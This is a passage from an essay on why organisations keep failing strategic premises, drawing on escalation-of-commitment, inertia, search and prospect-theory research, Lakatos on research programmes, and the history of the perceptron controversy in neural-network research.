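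Dissonance researchers have defended the theory more than they have defended the book. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a copy of a Psychology Today column co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones, replies to a New Yorker article that raised similar criticisms. It says the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last forever. It also calls the 1956 study's methods highly subjective and points to thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians who read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God and accepted it as true later believed more strongly in his divinity.

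That experiment is closer to what the strong claim needs, because it measured belief directly. But the comparison singles out the believers who accepted the article, and they may have differed from the rest to begin with. The column also discusses a 2024 replication across many laboratories, in which participants wrote essays against their own opinions. Their opinions moved towards what they had written, as the theory predicts, but feeling free to refuse made no clear difference, although it should have. The column argues that even participants who were meant to feel they had no choice felt they had some. Either way, coming to agree with your own essay is different from seeing a belief fail and holding it more firmly.

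A commenter in the *LessWrong* discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noticed that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues are an excellent example of their own theory, because their prediction failed and they responded by campaigning vigorously to spread it. But the example fits only if they went on believing it. If they knew the claims were false, as Kelly says, they were promoting something they no longer thought true. Managers also do this with strategies.

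Bad results may make some people surer of a premise some of the time, but this effect isn't needed to explain why organisations keep their premises. Executives who explain away each bad result will keep the premise even if they never become surer of it.

### Customers, investors and routines

Structural inertia can hold an organisation in place even when nobody is trying to justify a past decision. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, sociologists who studied how populations of organisations change, gave the standard explanation in 1984. They argued that customers and investors prefer organisations that do the same thing reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability requires settled routines, which are hard to change, so the organisations that survive tend to be inert.

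Customers can also hold a company in place by telling it what they want. A 1996 paper by Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower described how this happened in the disk-drive industry. Engineers at leading firms often built early versions of the next, smaller kind of drive. Marketing staff showed them to the firms' main customers, who weren't interested because they made larger computers and wanted more storage. Managers then put the money into improving the existing drives. New firms sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, improved the drives, and eventually took the older market as well.

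Those managers could have held to their premise without being frightened or stubborn. They asked their best customers, who truthfully said they didn't want the small drive that year, and believed them. But people who buy the existing product are a poor source of evidence about whether others will keep buying it, because anyone who has stopped wanting it is no longer there to ask.

Investors can have a similar effect. People who bought a company's shares for steady profits have little reason to welcome several years of losses in a business that others may understand better. If they want to bet on the new technology, they can buy shares in a newer firm. A chief executive who privately doubts the premise may therefore answer to people who have invested in it and can dismiss him. Penn Central kept up its dividend largely to reassure its lenders, which fits this explanation fairly well.

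Success strengthens routines, because people reasonably repeat what has worked. In *The Paradox of Success* (2000), Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith studied American airlines and trucking companies before and after deregulation, when the government stopped controlling much of what these companies charged and where they operated. Firms that had been more successful before deregulation were more likely to keep their old strategies afterwards, and keeping them led to worse performance.

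At the start of deregulation, a profitable airline had some reason to keep trusting its strategy, and more reason than an unprofitable one. But most of the evidence for that strategy came from a regulated market. Ten good years under the old rules may be strong evidence that a strategy suited those rules, but very weak evidence that it will suit the new ones. An executive who gives those years full weight under the new rules will need many bad years to change her mind.

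Audia and his colleagues then used a business simulation in the laboratory to study the effects of success. Participants who persisted after doing well were more satisfied with their past performance and more confident that their strategy was correct. They also set higher goals and asked for less information from critics. This last finding makes threat rigidity harder to diagnose from the outside. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton treated the use of fewer sources as a response to threat, but satisfied people did much the same in this study. A board that reads few reports and hears from few sceptics may feel threatened, or it may be satisfied with its performance.

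The simulation and the deregulation study are more convincing together than either is alone, because they have different limitations. The simulation omits most of what makes a real company inert, including its factories, contracts and shareholders. The deregulation study includes these constraints, but it can't easily distinguish overconfident managers from managers who wanted to change and couldn't.

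### Why bad news stays where it is

Evidence against a premise often reaches junior people before senior ones. Sales staff hear customers' complaints and engineers see a competitor's product, but they have to decide whether to report this. McEntire (2024) argues in *Dysmemic Pressure* that organisations can punish accurate reports so consistently that false ones replace them. McEntire calls this dysmemic pressure, which favours ideas that help the person who passes them on but harm the organisation.

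McEntire starts from a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which someone with information advises someone with the power to decide. The more their interests differ, the vaguer the advice becomes.

Let a project's true condition be a number *t* between 0 (hopeless) and 1 (excellent), with every value equally likely. Head office wants to give the project funding equal to *t*. The project manager knows *t*, but wants funding of *t* + *b*, where *b* measures how far her interests differ from the company's. Each of them is worse off the further funding is above or below the amount they want.

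She can't report *t* exactly. If head office believed exact reports, she would add *b* to each one, and head office would stop believing them. But she may be able to choose honestly between "in trouble" and "on track". Suppose she says "in trouble" whenever *t* is below some dividing line *c*. Head office then funds the average project in each group, which means *c*/2 after "in trouble" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "on track". For her to be honest on both sides of the line, a manager exactly on it must be indifferent between the two messages. The funding she wants, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two amounts:

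*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, so *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

If *b* is 0.1, the line is at 0.3. "On track" then covers every project from 0.3 to 1, so head office cannot tell one that is barely surviving from one that is thriving. If *b* is 0.2, the line drops to 0.1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, there is no line, so the manager's reports carry no information and head office rightly ignores them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

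McEntire adds a 1993 argument by the economist Canice Prendergast. When a boss rates subordinates by personal judgement, a report that contradicts the boss's opinion may look like incompetence and may lead the boss to check the subordinate's work. Subordinates can avoid both by reporting roughly what the boss already thinks. This system of evaluation makes even honest people behave like flatterers.

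These incentives are likely to be particularly strong when the evidence concerns a strategic premise. McEntire expects the pressure to grow when the person receiving information also evaluates the person supplying it, and when the consequences of being wrong arrive late. Everyone in a company knows what its chief executive believes about the future of the business. That belief may take ten years to be proved right or wrong, and an employee who was right in the first year may have left by then.

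But the economic model explains less than McEntire wants it to. In the model, head office isn't fooled, because it knows the manager's interests and knows that "on track" could mean anything from 0.3 upwards. So the model explains why executives might lack information, but not why they would feel sure of something false. To explain what McEntire calls "collective delusion", the paper relies on ideas about how beliefs spread: people remember simple stories, copy high-status colleagues and avoid contradicting what seems to be the common opinion. These ideas are plausible enough, but the paper doesn't measure the effects they describe, and McEntire calls the formula that ties the parts together a heuristic.

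The paper's examples also don't fit its theory neatly. Nokia's middle managers sent optimistic reports about Symbian, the company's smartphone software, although they knew it was failing. In the study that McEntire cites for this, Timo Vuori and Quy Huy gave fear a large part in the explanation, including middle managers' fear of their superiors, so the case could support the threat-rigidity account almost as well. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in the cold. Managers heard their warnings and overruled them, so better reporting would not have been enough.

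### Rigidity in good times

The commitment and inertia account differs most clearly from threat rigidity in what it predicts for an organisation that is doing well. If threat narrows attention, a company in no apparent danger should be fairly open to evidence against its premise, and should become less open as its managers grow alarmed. If routines, customers and careers make the company resist such evidence, it should be about as closed in its best year as in its worst, and may even be more closed, since success has just confirmed the routines.

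Escalation of commitment fits this account awkwardly, because by definition it follows a bad result. In Staw's experiment, all the students with a failing division faced the same threat to the imaginary company, so that threat can't explain why those who had chosen the division themselves gave it more money. But only those students faced a threat to their self-image, and the meta-analysis found that ego threat increases escalation. It would be strange to call this threat rigidity in a single person, because threat rigidity predicts that people return to what they have practised most, and these students had made their choice only once.

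Replacing the people in charge is another way to test these explanations. If executives are protecting their own past decisions, a successor from outside should find it easier to give up the premise, but if customers and routines hold the company in place, the successor will soon make the same choices. A frightened successor should be rigid too. Stopping rules, which set the conditions for ending a project in advance, should do more to counter self-justification than pressure from customers who want the old product.

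Finding a rigid company in a prosperous year would show that rigidity can occur without threat, but threat might still make that company more rigid. To test this, researchers have to compare similar organisations with and without a threat, or follow the same organisations as a threat emerges.

According to the commitment and inertia account, Polaroid's executives asked where the film was in a digital camera because their company and careers had been built on film. On this account, they would have asked the same question even if nobody had been worried.

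## The search account: poor results push organisations to change and take risks

The search account predicts that managers will keep a strategy while results are good and look for another when results are poor. The threat-rigidity account predicts instead that an organisation will hold to its strategy more tightly as its results get worse.

This account is plausible for several reasons. Looking for a new strategy takes time, and managers have little reason to spend it while the present one works. A bad year is evidence that something is wrong, so by Bayes' rule they should become less sure of the strategy. Colleagues who always doubted it are taken more seriously. A company with a failing product also has less profit to lose by experimenting. If the company is near bankruptcy, its shareholders may even want it to gamble, since they keep the gains if the gamble succeeds and the lenders bear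 much of the loss if it fails.

For good years, this account makes much the same prediction as the inertia account, that managers will ignore evidence against their premise. For bad years, the inertia account predicts that they will keep ignoring it, while the search account predicts that they will start to consider it.

### Search that starts with a problem

Richard Cyert and James March set out the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Managers can't compare every possible strategy, so they look for one that is good enough. Their aspiration level is the result they count as good enough, and they base it on their own past results and those of similar firms. When results fall below it, they begin what Cyert and March called problemistic search, and stop when they find a solution they expect to bring results back up.

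Managers first look for causes close to the problem. If a newspaper's advertising revenue falls, they will ask whether the rates are too high or the sales staff too few. If that doesn't help, they search more widely, and Cyert and March expected them to turn to parts of the organisation that are too weak to defend their budgets. The belief that people will go on reading printed news is only distantly related to advertising rates, so the managers will question it late, if at all. If a new sales director brings revenue back up for a year, they will stop searching.

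A company can therefore search hard and change a good deal without questioning its premise. The theory predicts that the company will revise its premise only if the nearer solutions fail and managers stay dissatisfied for long enough.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a different reason to expect boldness after poor results. In a 1979 paper, they asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and taking an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's average loss is larger, at 3,200, but 92% of participants chose it. When the same amounts were gains, most people took the certain 3,000.

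Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that pain grows with the square root of the loss. The certain loss then hurts by √3,000, or about 54.8. The gamble hurts by 0.8 × √4,000, or about 50.6, so it feels better although it loses more. (Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people give a high probability such as 80% too little weight, which makes the gamble look better still.)

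Researchers who apply this to companies usually treat the aspiration level as the reference point. An executive whose results are below it feels she is already losing, and may choose a project that will probably deepen the loss but might erase it. This is a big step from the original choices, which involved individuals, imaginary money and exact odds. An executive rarely knows the odds and usually has to persuade a board.

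Prospect theory also predicts risk-taking, which isn't the same as change. A film company that spends the last of its money on another film factory is gambling, and so is one that closes its factories to make cameras. Someone who wants to recover a loss could choose either. The first choice would be escalation of commitment and would leave the premise unchanged. Prospect theory contradicts threat rigidity only when the familiar course is also the safe one, and the familiar course is often risky for an organisation whose premise is failing.

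### An aspiration level that follows results down

Managers search when they are dissatisfied, so it matters how long they stay dissatisfied. A common way to model this is to assume that they update the aspiration level after each result:

new level = *a* × old level + (1 − *a*) × last result

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much weight managers give to the past. Suppose *a* is 0.7, the old aspiration level is 10, and results have dropped to 6 and stay there. The first shortfall is 4. The next aspiration level is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and the one after that is 0.7 × 8.8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.96. The shortfall has shrunk from 4 to 1.96, although results have not improved. Two periods later it is below 1. If managers ignore shortfalls smaller than 1, they will then stop searching, even though the company is doing as badly as when they began.

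A slow decline may never start a search at all. Suppose that results begin at the aspiration level and then fall by 0.3 every year, and that the aspiration level follows them down with a lag. After ten years results have fallen by 3 but are only 0.97 below the aspiration level, and this shortfall never exceeds 1, however long the decline lasts. Managers of such a company might reasonably describe each year as slightly below expectations.

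A higher *a* keeps managers dissatisfied for longer. With *a* at 0.9, the shortfall in the first example would still be 3.24 after two periods. In *Sticky aspirations*, Greve (2002) compared organisations that adjust quickly, because they concentrate on current performance, with organisations that adjust slowly. He found from radio stations' format changes that slow adjustment was common, and that adjustment was even slower in competitive markets. This supports the search account.

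Comparison with other firms can keep a company's aspiration level up when its own past results don't, but only if the other firms are doing better. When a whole industry depends on the same failing premise, its firms decline together and each looks normal compared with the rest. Managers also have some choice over which firms they compare theirs with. In *Self-Assessment Versus Self-Improvement Motives*, Blettner, Koliloglu and Lechler describe earlier research in which decision makers protected their self-image by choosing weaker firms for comparison.

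### Attention to survival

In 1992 James March and Zur Shapira published a model in which managers have a second reference point, the level of resources at which the organisation ceases to exist. How much risk they take depends on which of the two they are thinking about.

Suppose a company has $10 million and wants $30 million. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $10 million. Managers focused on the $30 million will be inclined to accept, because nothing safer will get them there. Faced with the same position and odds, managers focused on survival will refuse, because the company has an even chance of going bankrupt.

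As an organisation runs out of resources, it focuses more on survival. A declining organisation may therefore take more risks while its results are only disappointing, and fewer once its survival is in danger. This would help to reconcile the search account with threat rigidity, because each would describe a different stage of decline.

Audia and Greve (2006) applied the idea to shipbuilders in *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry*. A small yard has fewer resources to absorb a loss, so poor results should turn its managers' attention to survival sooner. When results fell below the aspiration level, small firms did become less likely to expand their factories, while large firms did not.

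That result supports the model, but small yards that were losing money might also have been unable to expand because banks wouldn't lend to them, whatever their managers were thinking about. Attention is hard to observe, and if a researcher can decide afterwards that a cautious company must have been thinking about survival and a bold one about its targets, the model will fit any behaviour.

An experimenter can avoid this by directing people's attention before they choose. *Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) tested the idea of a shifting focus this way. In the first of its four randomised studies, people focused on the aspiration level were more likely to choose the risky option when they were below that level than when they were above it. This supports the part of the model about targets, but it doesn't show when a board's attention would move from its targets to its survival.

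Caution about survival also isn't quite the same as threat rigidity. In Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's theory, a frightened manager returns to what she has practised most, whereas a manager who is cautious about survival should give up a familiar practice if it is using up the cash. Large cars were Chrysler's well-learned response in the oil crisis, but building thousands that nobody had ordered was not cautious.

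### Performance and change in practice

Greve's best-known test, published in 1998, also used radio stations. Changing format is a serious decision because a station that drops rock music for news risks losing its existing listeners. Stations were less likely to change format when they were performing well relative to their aspiration level. In a 2003 study of Japanese shipbuilders, Greve found that firms also launched fewer new products when their performance was above their aspiration level.

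Findings like these don't show that failing firms change more as their results worsen. Audia and Greve pointed out in 2006 that most studies had estimated a single average effect across good and bad performance. If successful firms become more cautious as their results improve, such a study will find that better performance goes with less risk, even if failing firms do nothing about their failure. Only a few studies had separated good performance from bad, and Audia and Greve listed four that had found risk-taking when performance was below the aspiration level, including Greve's 1998 study.

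Several meta-analyses have combined the many studies published since. Blettner and colleagues analysed 99 studies that compared a firm's performance with that of other firms, with about 1.8 million yearly observations in total. Below the aspiration level, the average correlation between performance and responses such as strategic change, risk-taking and research spending was −0.084, meaning that firms responded more as performance fell. Above that level, the correlation was 0.007, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

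A correlation of −0.084 is small. If failing firms were divided into two equal halves by the size of their shortfall, and half of all the firms made some strategic change, about 54% of the firms with the larger shortfalls would change, against 46% of the others. Bad results push firms towards change, but predicting change from the size of the shortfall alone would be little more accurate than chance.

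The correlation also varies widely between settings. Blettner and colleagues put the average between −0.113 and −0.055, so there is little doubt that it is below zero, but they estimated that the true correlation in different settings ranges from −0.338 to 0.171. If the settings follow a bell curve, a larger shortfall goes with less response in roughly a quarter of them. The prediction that failing organisations pull back therefore seems to be wrong on average, though it still holds fairly often.

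Part of the variation depends on which firms a company is compared with. The correlation was −0.098 when researchers used similar firms, such as direct rivals, and almost exactly zero when they used the industry's top performers. The second figure is based on only seven results, but it is plausible that a mediocre company doesn't reorganise itself every time it fails to match the market leader. A new competitor that has abandoned the industry's premise may far outperform the other firms without worrying them, because they don't regard it as similar to themselves.

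*Unfinished business* (2023) covers 205 studies and about 3.4 million yearly observations, including comparisons with a firm's own past. The correlation below the aspiration level was −0.076, and again there was no clear average effect above it. The paper then splits the results above the level into increases and decreases in response, with averages of 0.087 and −0.077. That split doesn't reveal much, because sorting results by the sign of the correlation guarantees one positive average and one negative one.

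The same paper argues that experience in the job makes executives less responsive to failure. Below the aspiration level, the correlation was −0.059 in studies that included a measure such as the chief executive's tenure, and −0.110 in studies that didn't. But this compares studies that included such a measure with studies that didn't, rather than long-serving executives with new ones, and the two sets of studies may differ in many other ways. Two studies that the paper cites give more direct evidence, as both found that more experienced executives responded less to poor performance.

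Other reviews also found that the results vary. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, combined 259 results from 154 studies and found that responses to performance depended heavily on the circumstances. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021) set out to explain conflicting results across 113 studies. Xue, Chen and Wu (2023), in *Performance feedback and firms’ strategic actions*, reviewed 101 studies from more than 18 countries and found that firms generally took more strategic action both below and above the aspiration level, whereas the two reviews discussed earlier found no clear effect above it. The relationship between performance and action was much stronger in countries where managers have more discretion. This fits the search account, since managers can't act on dissatisfaction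 if owners, unions or the law leave them little room. It also fits the view that structural constraints hold organisations in place.

These five reviews cover the same literature and must share many studies, so they are not independent confirmations. The studies also measure different things. Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, found that some define risk-taking as the tendency to take a risk at all and others as the amount at stake. A board that approves ten small experiments and rejects one enormous acquisition has become bolder by the first definition but more timid by the second. Some studies also measure aspirations against current performance, and others against accumulated wealth. In Hahn and Lehman's simulations, the choice of definition affected organisations' long-run performance and survival rates.

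Verver and colleagues reported stronger evidence that poor performance leads organisations to search than that it leads them to change. This may be the most important finding for strategic premises. Even when an organisation does change, it may keep its premise. A newspaper that doubles its research budget to develop a cheaper printing process counts as having responded, as does one that closes its presses. A radio station that switches from rock to news still depends on the belief that people want to listen to the radio.

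### Losing resources and losing control

The average correlation would be small if nearly all organisations responded a little to failure, or if many responded strongly and others froze. In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (2006), George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed a way to predict which organisations would respond strongly and which would freeze. They noticed that research on prospect theory mostly concerned the loss of tangible resources such as money, while research on threat rigidity mostly concerned situations that people couldn't control. The usual definition of a threat includes both loss of resources and loss of control, so they suggested separating the two.

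George and colleagues' theory concerns threats to an organisation's legitimacy, meaning its acceptance by the outsiders it depends on. They predict that decision makers who think they are about to lose resources will try something unconventional, while those who think they are about to lose control will copy respected organisations in their field. An example they give of lost resources is the University of Wisconsin, which abandoned its usual way of arguing for its budget when the state's contribution fell. Their examples of lost control include pharmacists who followed their profession's approved behaviour more closely when outsiders challenged their autonomy.

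Managers often see both losses at once. In the studies that George and colleagues cite, perceptions of the two correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so they overlap a good deal but aren't the same. In interviews that March and Shapira published in 1987, managers thought risks were easier to justify when they were missing their targets, but they also felt readier to take risks when the company had plenty of assets and they seemed to control its future.

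When decision makers can't tell which loss they face, George and colleagues expect them to respond to both, one in substance and the other for show. They expect the party with more power over the organisation to get the substantive response. They cite research on companies whose boards wanted share buybacks. The companies formally adopted buyback programmes, but chief executives who opposed the programmes didn't carry them out. An organisation could deal with evidence against its premise in the same way, by announcing a bold new programme while spending nearly all its money on the existing business.

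Penn Central looks a little like this, since it invented new ways to borrow and kept paying the conventional dividend, but the dividend was an expensive symbol.

The distinction between resources and control is a good one, but it is easy to apply after the fact. George and colleagues draw examples of both from the upheaval in Eastern Europe. They count the unusual new networks formed by firms that lost their Soviet markets as a response to lost resources, and the copying of Western methods by other firms in the region as a response to lost control. But both groups had surely lost some resources and some control. The 2006 paper reports no new data, and to test the theory a researcher would have to ask managers how they see a threat before they respond to it.

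Conformity in this theory also differs from the rigidity that Staw and his colleagues described. They expected a threatened organisation to repeat its own established practices, while George and colleagues expect it to copy others. An Eastern European factory that adopts a Western company's structure is conforming, but it is also changing a great deal. A company that copies its peers will keep a failing premise if most of its industry still holds it, but will drop the premise if the others have already done so.

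The theory deliberately leaves out organisations that do nothing. George and colleagues explain that doing nothing under threat could count as taking a risk but might also result from inertia, which would confuse their argument. Leaving these organisations out is a reasonable way to keep the theory simple, but an organisation that holds to a failing premise is often doing nothing.

They add in a footnote that under extreme uncertainty and loss, prospect theory's predictions resemble those of threat rigidity. An organisation would then be most ready to revise its premise when results were bad enough to start a search but not yet bad enough to frighten everyone. Whether companies behave this way depends on how they respond to danger itself, which the performance studies don't measure.

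On the search account, Polaroid's executives had little reason to want a digital camera while film still earned much more. They would have started looking for another business only after film's results disappointed them.

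## The case for persistence: holding on can be reasonable

If managers kept a premise because the evidence at the time still favoured it, their behaviour can be explained without fear, pride or complacency. Observers who call a company rigid usually know how its strategy turned out, and might have called the same behaviour determined if the market had recovered. Staw himself asked in 1981 whether the familiar examples of escalation of commitment showed a real tendency to err, or were "just a post hoc reconstruction of events" by observers who knew which decisions had turned out badly.

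### Ambiguous results

The management researcher Michael Bowen leaned towards the second answer. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues restated his argument that a result can show a project is failing only if someone has decided beforehand what would count as failure. Otherwise, a loss in the second year may be a bad sign or an ordinary cost of starting up. They also complained that escalation researchers had never explained how a situation could be both "failed or failing" and "uncertain".

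In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) tested the idea on 208 students who made investment decisions. He varied how clear the results were and whether the students had standards for judging them. Students who found the results ambiguous reinvested more than those who found them clearly bad, who stopped investing. Having a standard also reduced reinvestment when results fell below it.

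A later experiment, *The effects of feedback equivocality on escalation of commitment*, tested ambiguity separately from bad news. Subjects repeatedly chose how much to spend on marketing a software product. Some first received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, then all received bad feedback. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending, and they increased it less if they had a standard for judging the results. They had some reason to treat the first clear losses as more noise, but the experiment doesn't show that the amounts they spent were sensible.

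Waiting can also be valuable. A closed factory may be very expensive to reopen, but a company that keeps it running for another year can still close it then. The economist Avinash Dixit therefore argued that when returns are uncertain, a firm may do best to keep operating at a loss for a while. Bragger, Bragger and colleagues (1998), in *Hyteresis and Uncertainty*, found that people who received more variable feedback stayed in a losing investment longer. Those who could buy more information left sooner, which suggests that at least some of the others were waiting to find out more. *When Success Breeds Failure* replicated both results.

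But ambiguity doesn't explain all delay. *Equity stakes and exit* reports an experiment in which subjects decided when to close a failing venture. It was designed so that the best time to leave was known, even allowing for the value of waiting. Subjects who received the venture's cash flows and controlled the decision discounted bad news, stayed too optimistic and left late, while subjects without those incentives left at nearly the best time. Like the first group, most executives have something at stake, whether shares, bonuses or a reputation, and this may be part of why they sincerely believe the evidence is still unclear.

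Vancouver's 1986 world fair, EXPO 86, shows how hard such cases are to judge afterwards. Staw and Jerry Ross treated it as a model case of escalation. William Bennett, the premier of British Columbia, kept supporting the fair as its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion and its expected operating loss passed $300 million. Bennett told Radzicki and colleagues that the fair was meant to attract tourists, trade and international attention and to develop its site, so it could be worth holding at a loss. He may have been right, but he gave this explanation after critics had attacked the decision. Hindsight could have shaped both his account of his goals and the researchers' view that he had made a mistake.

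### When to stop

Suppose a manager puts the odds at 4 to 1 that her premise is true, and each setback is twice as likely if the premise is false, so each setback halves those odds. Suppose also that finishing the project would cost another $1 million at any stage, and would bring in $5 million if the premise is true and nothing if it is false.

| Setbacks so far | Odds on the premise | Probability | Expected income from finishing |
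|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% | $4.0 million |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | $3.3 million |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | $2.5 million |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% | $1.7 million |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% | $1.0 million |
| 5 | 1 to 8 | 11% | $0.6 million |

After three setbacks she should think that the premise is probably false and carry on anyway, because she expects to get back more than she spends. The fourth setback brings her to break-even, and after the fifth she should stop. (If she can stop partway through and save some of the money, continuing is worth slightly more than the table suggests. This is the value of waiting that Dixit described.)

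The stopping point depends heavily on the payoff and on how strongly each setback counts against the premise. If success would bring in $20 million, she should continue until the seventh setback. If success would bring in $5 million but each setback is only 1.25 times as likely when the premise is false as when it is true, she should continue until the thirteenth. An outsider who sees her continue after twelve setbacks in a row will probably think she is being irrational.

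A second manager who explains away every setback keeps her odds at 4 to 1. Through the first three setbacks she acts exactly as the first manager does, so an observer can't tell them apart from their spending, but could by asking each of them after every setback how confident she is. The second manager is already wrong not to lower her odds, even though continuing is still the right decision.

A manager can also correctly lower her estimate of the odds after each setback and still never stop, if she raises her estimate of the payoff each time. If she doubles it, the expected income can go up even as the premise becomes less likely. Supporters of a troubled project often discover new benefits in it. So she needs to write down her estimate of the payoff in advance, as well as the standard for failure.

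The hardest number to estimate honestly is how much more likely a setback is if the premise is false than if it is true. A manager who doesn't want to stop can always argue that the setback would have happened even if the premise were true, and is sometimes right.

### Lakatos on protecting a core belief

Philosophers of science have faced the same difficulty. Karl Popper thought that scientists should give up a theory when its predictions fail, but good scientists often don't. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones during the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. Astronomers kept the theory in the meantime, and they were right to, because the shift was too small for their instruments to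 detect.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, tried to distinguish reasonable persistence from stubbornness. He described a research programme as having a "hard core" of beliefs that its members have decided not to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions. They need both to make a prediction. When the prediction fails, they keep the core and change something in the belt. A company does much the same when it keeps its strategic premise and blames the price, the packaging or the recession.

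Lakatos imagines a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. The Newtonian keeps the theory and suggests that an unknown planet is pulling the first one off course, works out where that planet must be, and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. If he doesn't find it, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he may question its instruments.

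Each of these apparent excuses gives astronomers a place to look for something they had no other reason to expect. By Lakatos's test, a programme is progressive if the changes to its belt predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain failures after the event, or if the new predictions keep failing. His main example of degeneration was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. After the revolution came in Russia instead, Marxists devised an explanation.

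The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice kept Newton's theory when a planet strayed from its predicted path, and proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. For Uranus, he calculated the unseen planet's position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to it. For Mercury, he proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, because this time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Proposing Vulcan was still as reasonable as proposing Neptune, and perhaps more so, since the method had just worked.

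A setback lowers the odds that a core belief is true. An excuse that predicts nothing new can't raise them again, but a risky prediction that comes true can, because that outcome would have been unlikely if the belief were false. In 2001 Polaroid claimed that a better printer would release a hidden demand for digital prints. This was a fairly good excuse by that standard because the company could have checked it, though it had left itself very little time to do so.

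The test has a serious weakness because a degenerating programme can recover. With Lakatos's encouragement, Peter Urbach argued in 1974 that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large rises in IQ from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend had already seen the problem. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they needn't, the test never requires anyone to stop. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice, which largely concedes Feyerabend's point.

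A scientific field can let a few people persist with an idea that seems to be failing, because most of their colleagues can work on something else. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers, and blamed the many exceptions on impure samples. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded, after long work on purification, that the idea had no foundation. A few chemists kept trying, but it was only after 1910 that Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that an element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights, which chemical methods can't separate. Prout's followers had been right about the impurity, although not about what kind it was.

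A company has to pay for the time it spends waiting, and it usually has only one main strategy. It therefore needs to weigh the cost of waiting, as well as whether its premise still produces successful predictions, when deciding whether to hold on.

### Neural networks after the perceptron

AI research has a famous case of persistence. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple machine that learns from its mistakes. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines can't do.

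The simplest example is "exclusive or", where the machine should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *v* and *w* and the threshold *t*. To answer no when both inputs are off, the machine needs *t* to be at least 0. To answer yes when only one is on, it needs *v* and *w* each to be greater than *t*. But then *v* + *w* is greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*, and the machine wrongly answers yes when both are on. Training cannot fix this, because no correct weights exist.

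A network with another layer of units between input and output can solve the problem. Nobody at the time had a good method of training that layer, and Minsky and Papert made an informed guess that the extension would be sterile. Their result about single layers, however, was a theorem. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the official history treated the guess as if it were also a theorem, so that Minsky and Papert appeared to have proved that neural networks had to be abandoned. He attributes this version to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate explicit symbols and was gaining funds and authority of its own. Researchers could still reasonably interpret the evidence in several ways.

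Many of them left anyway. Rosenblatt died in 1971. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to signal processing, where similar learning methods were useful, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to symbolic AI. A few researchers elsewhere, such as Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, kept studying networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, which trains the middle layers by working backwards from the error in the output to find how much each weight contributed. Networks trained this way could learn "exclusive or". Interest revived, faded again in the 1990s, and has remained strong since 2012, when a large network trained on graphics chips easily won a major image-recognition contest.

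By Lakatos's test, the neural network research programme appeared to be degenerating in the 1970s and progressive after 1986. Researchers kept its core belief, that networks of simple units can learn to do intelligent things, but they added layers and changed how they trained them. This let networks do things that a single layer provably couldn't.

But people tell this story because the persistent researchers won, and nobody has counted the equally stubborn groups whose ideas went nowhere. The researchers were also just a few academics with modest grants, so a small chance of a very large success was enough to justify carrying on. That doesn't mean a funding agency in 1970 should have spent most of its AI budget on them.

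Hindsight distorted the history of neural networks, first making those who persisted with them look foolish and later those who doubted them. According to Olazaran, people rewrote the official history after the revival of the late 1980s. Papert (1988) complained that the standard version gave him a part in a "romantic story" with echoes of a fairy tale.

### More computing power, more capable models

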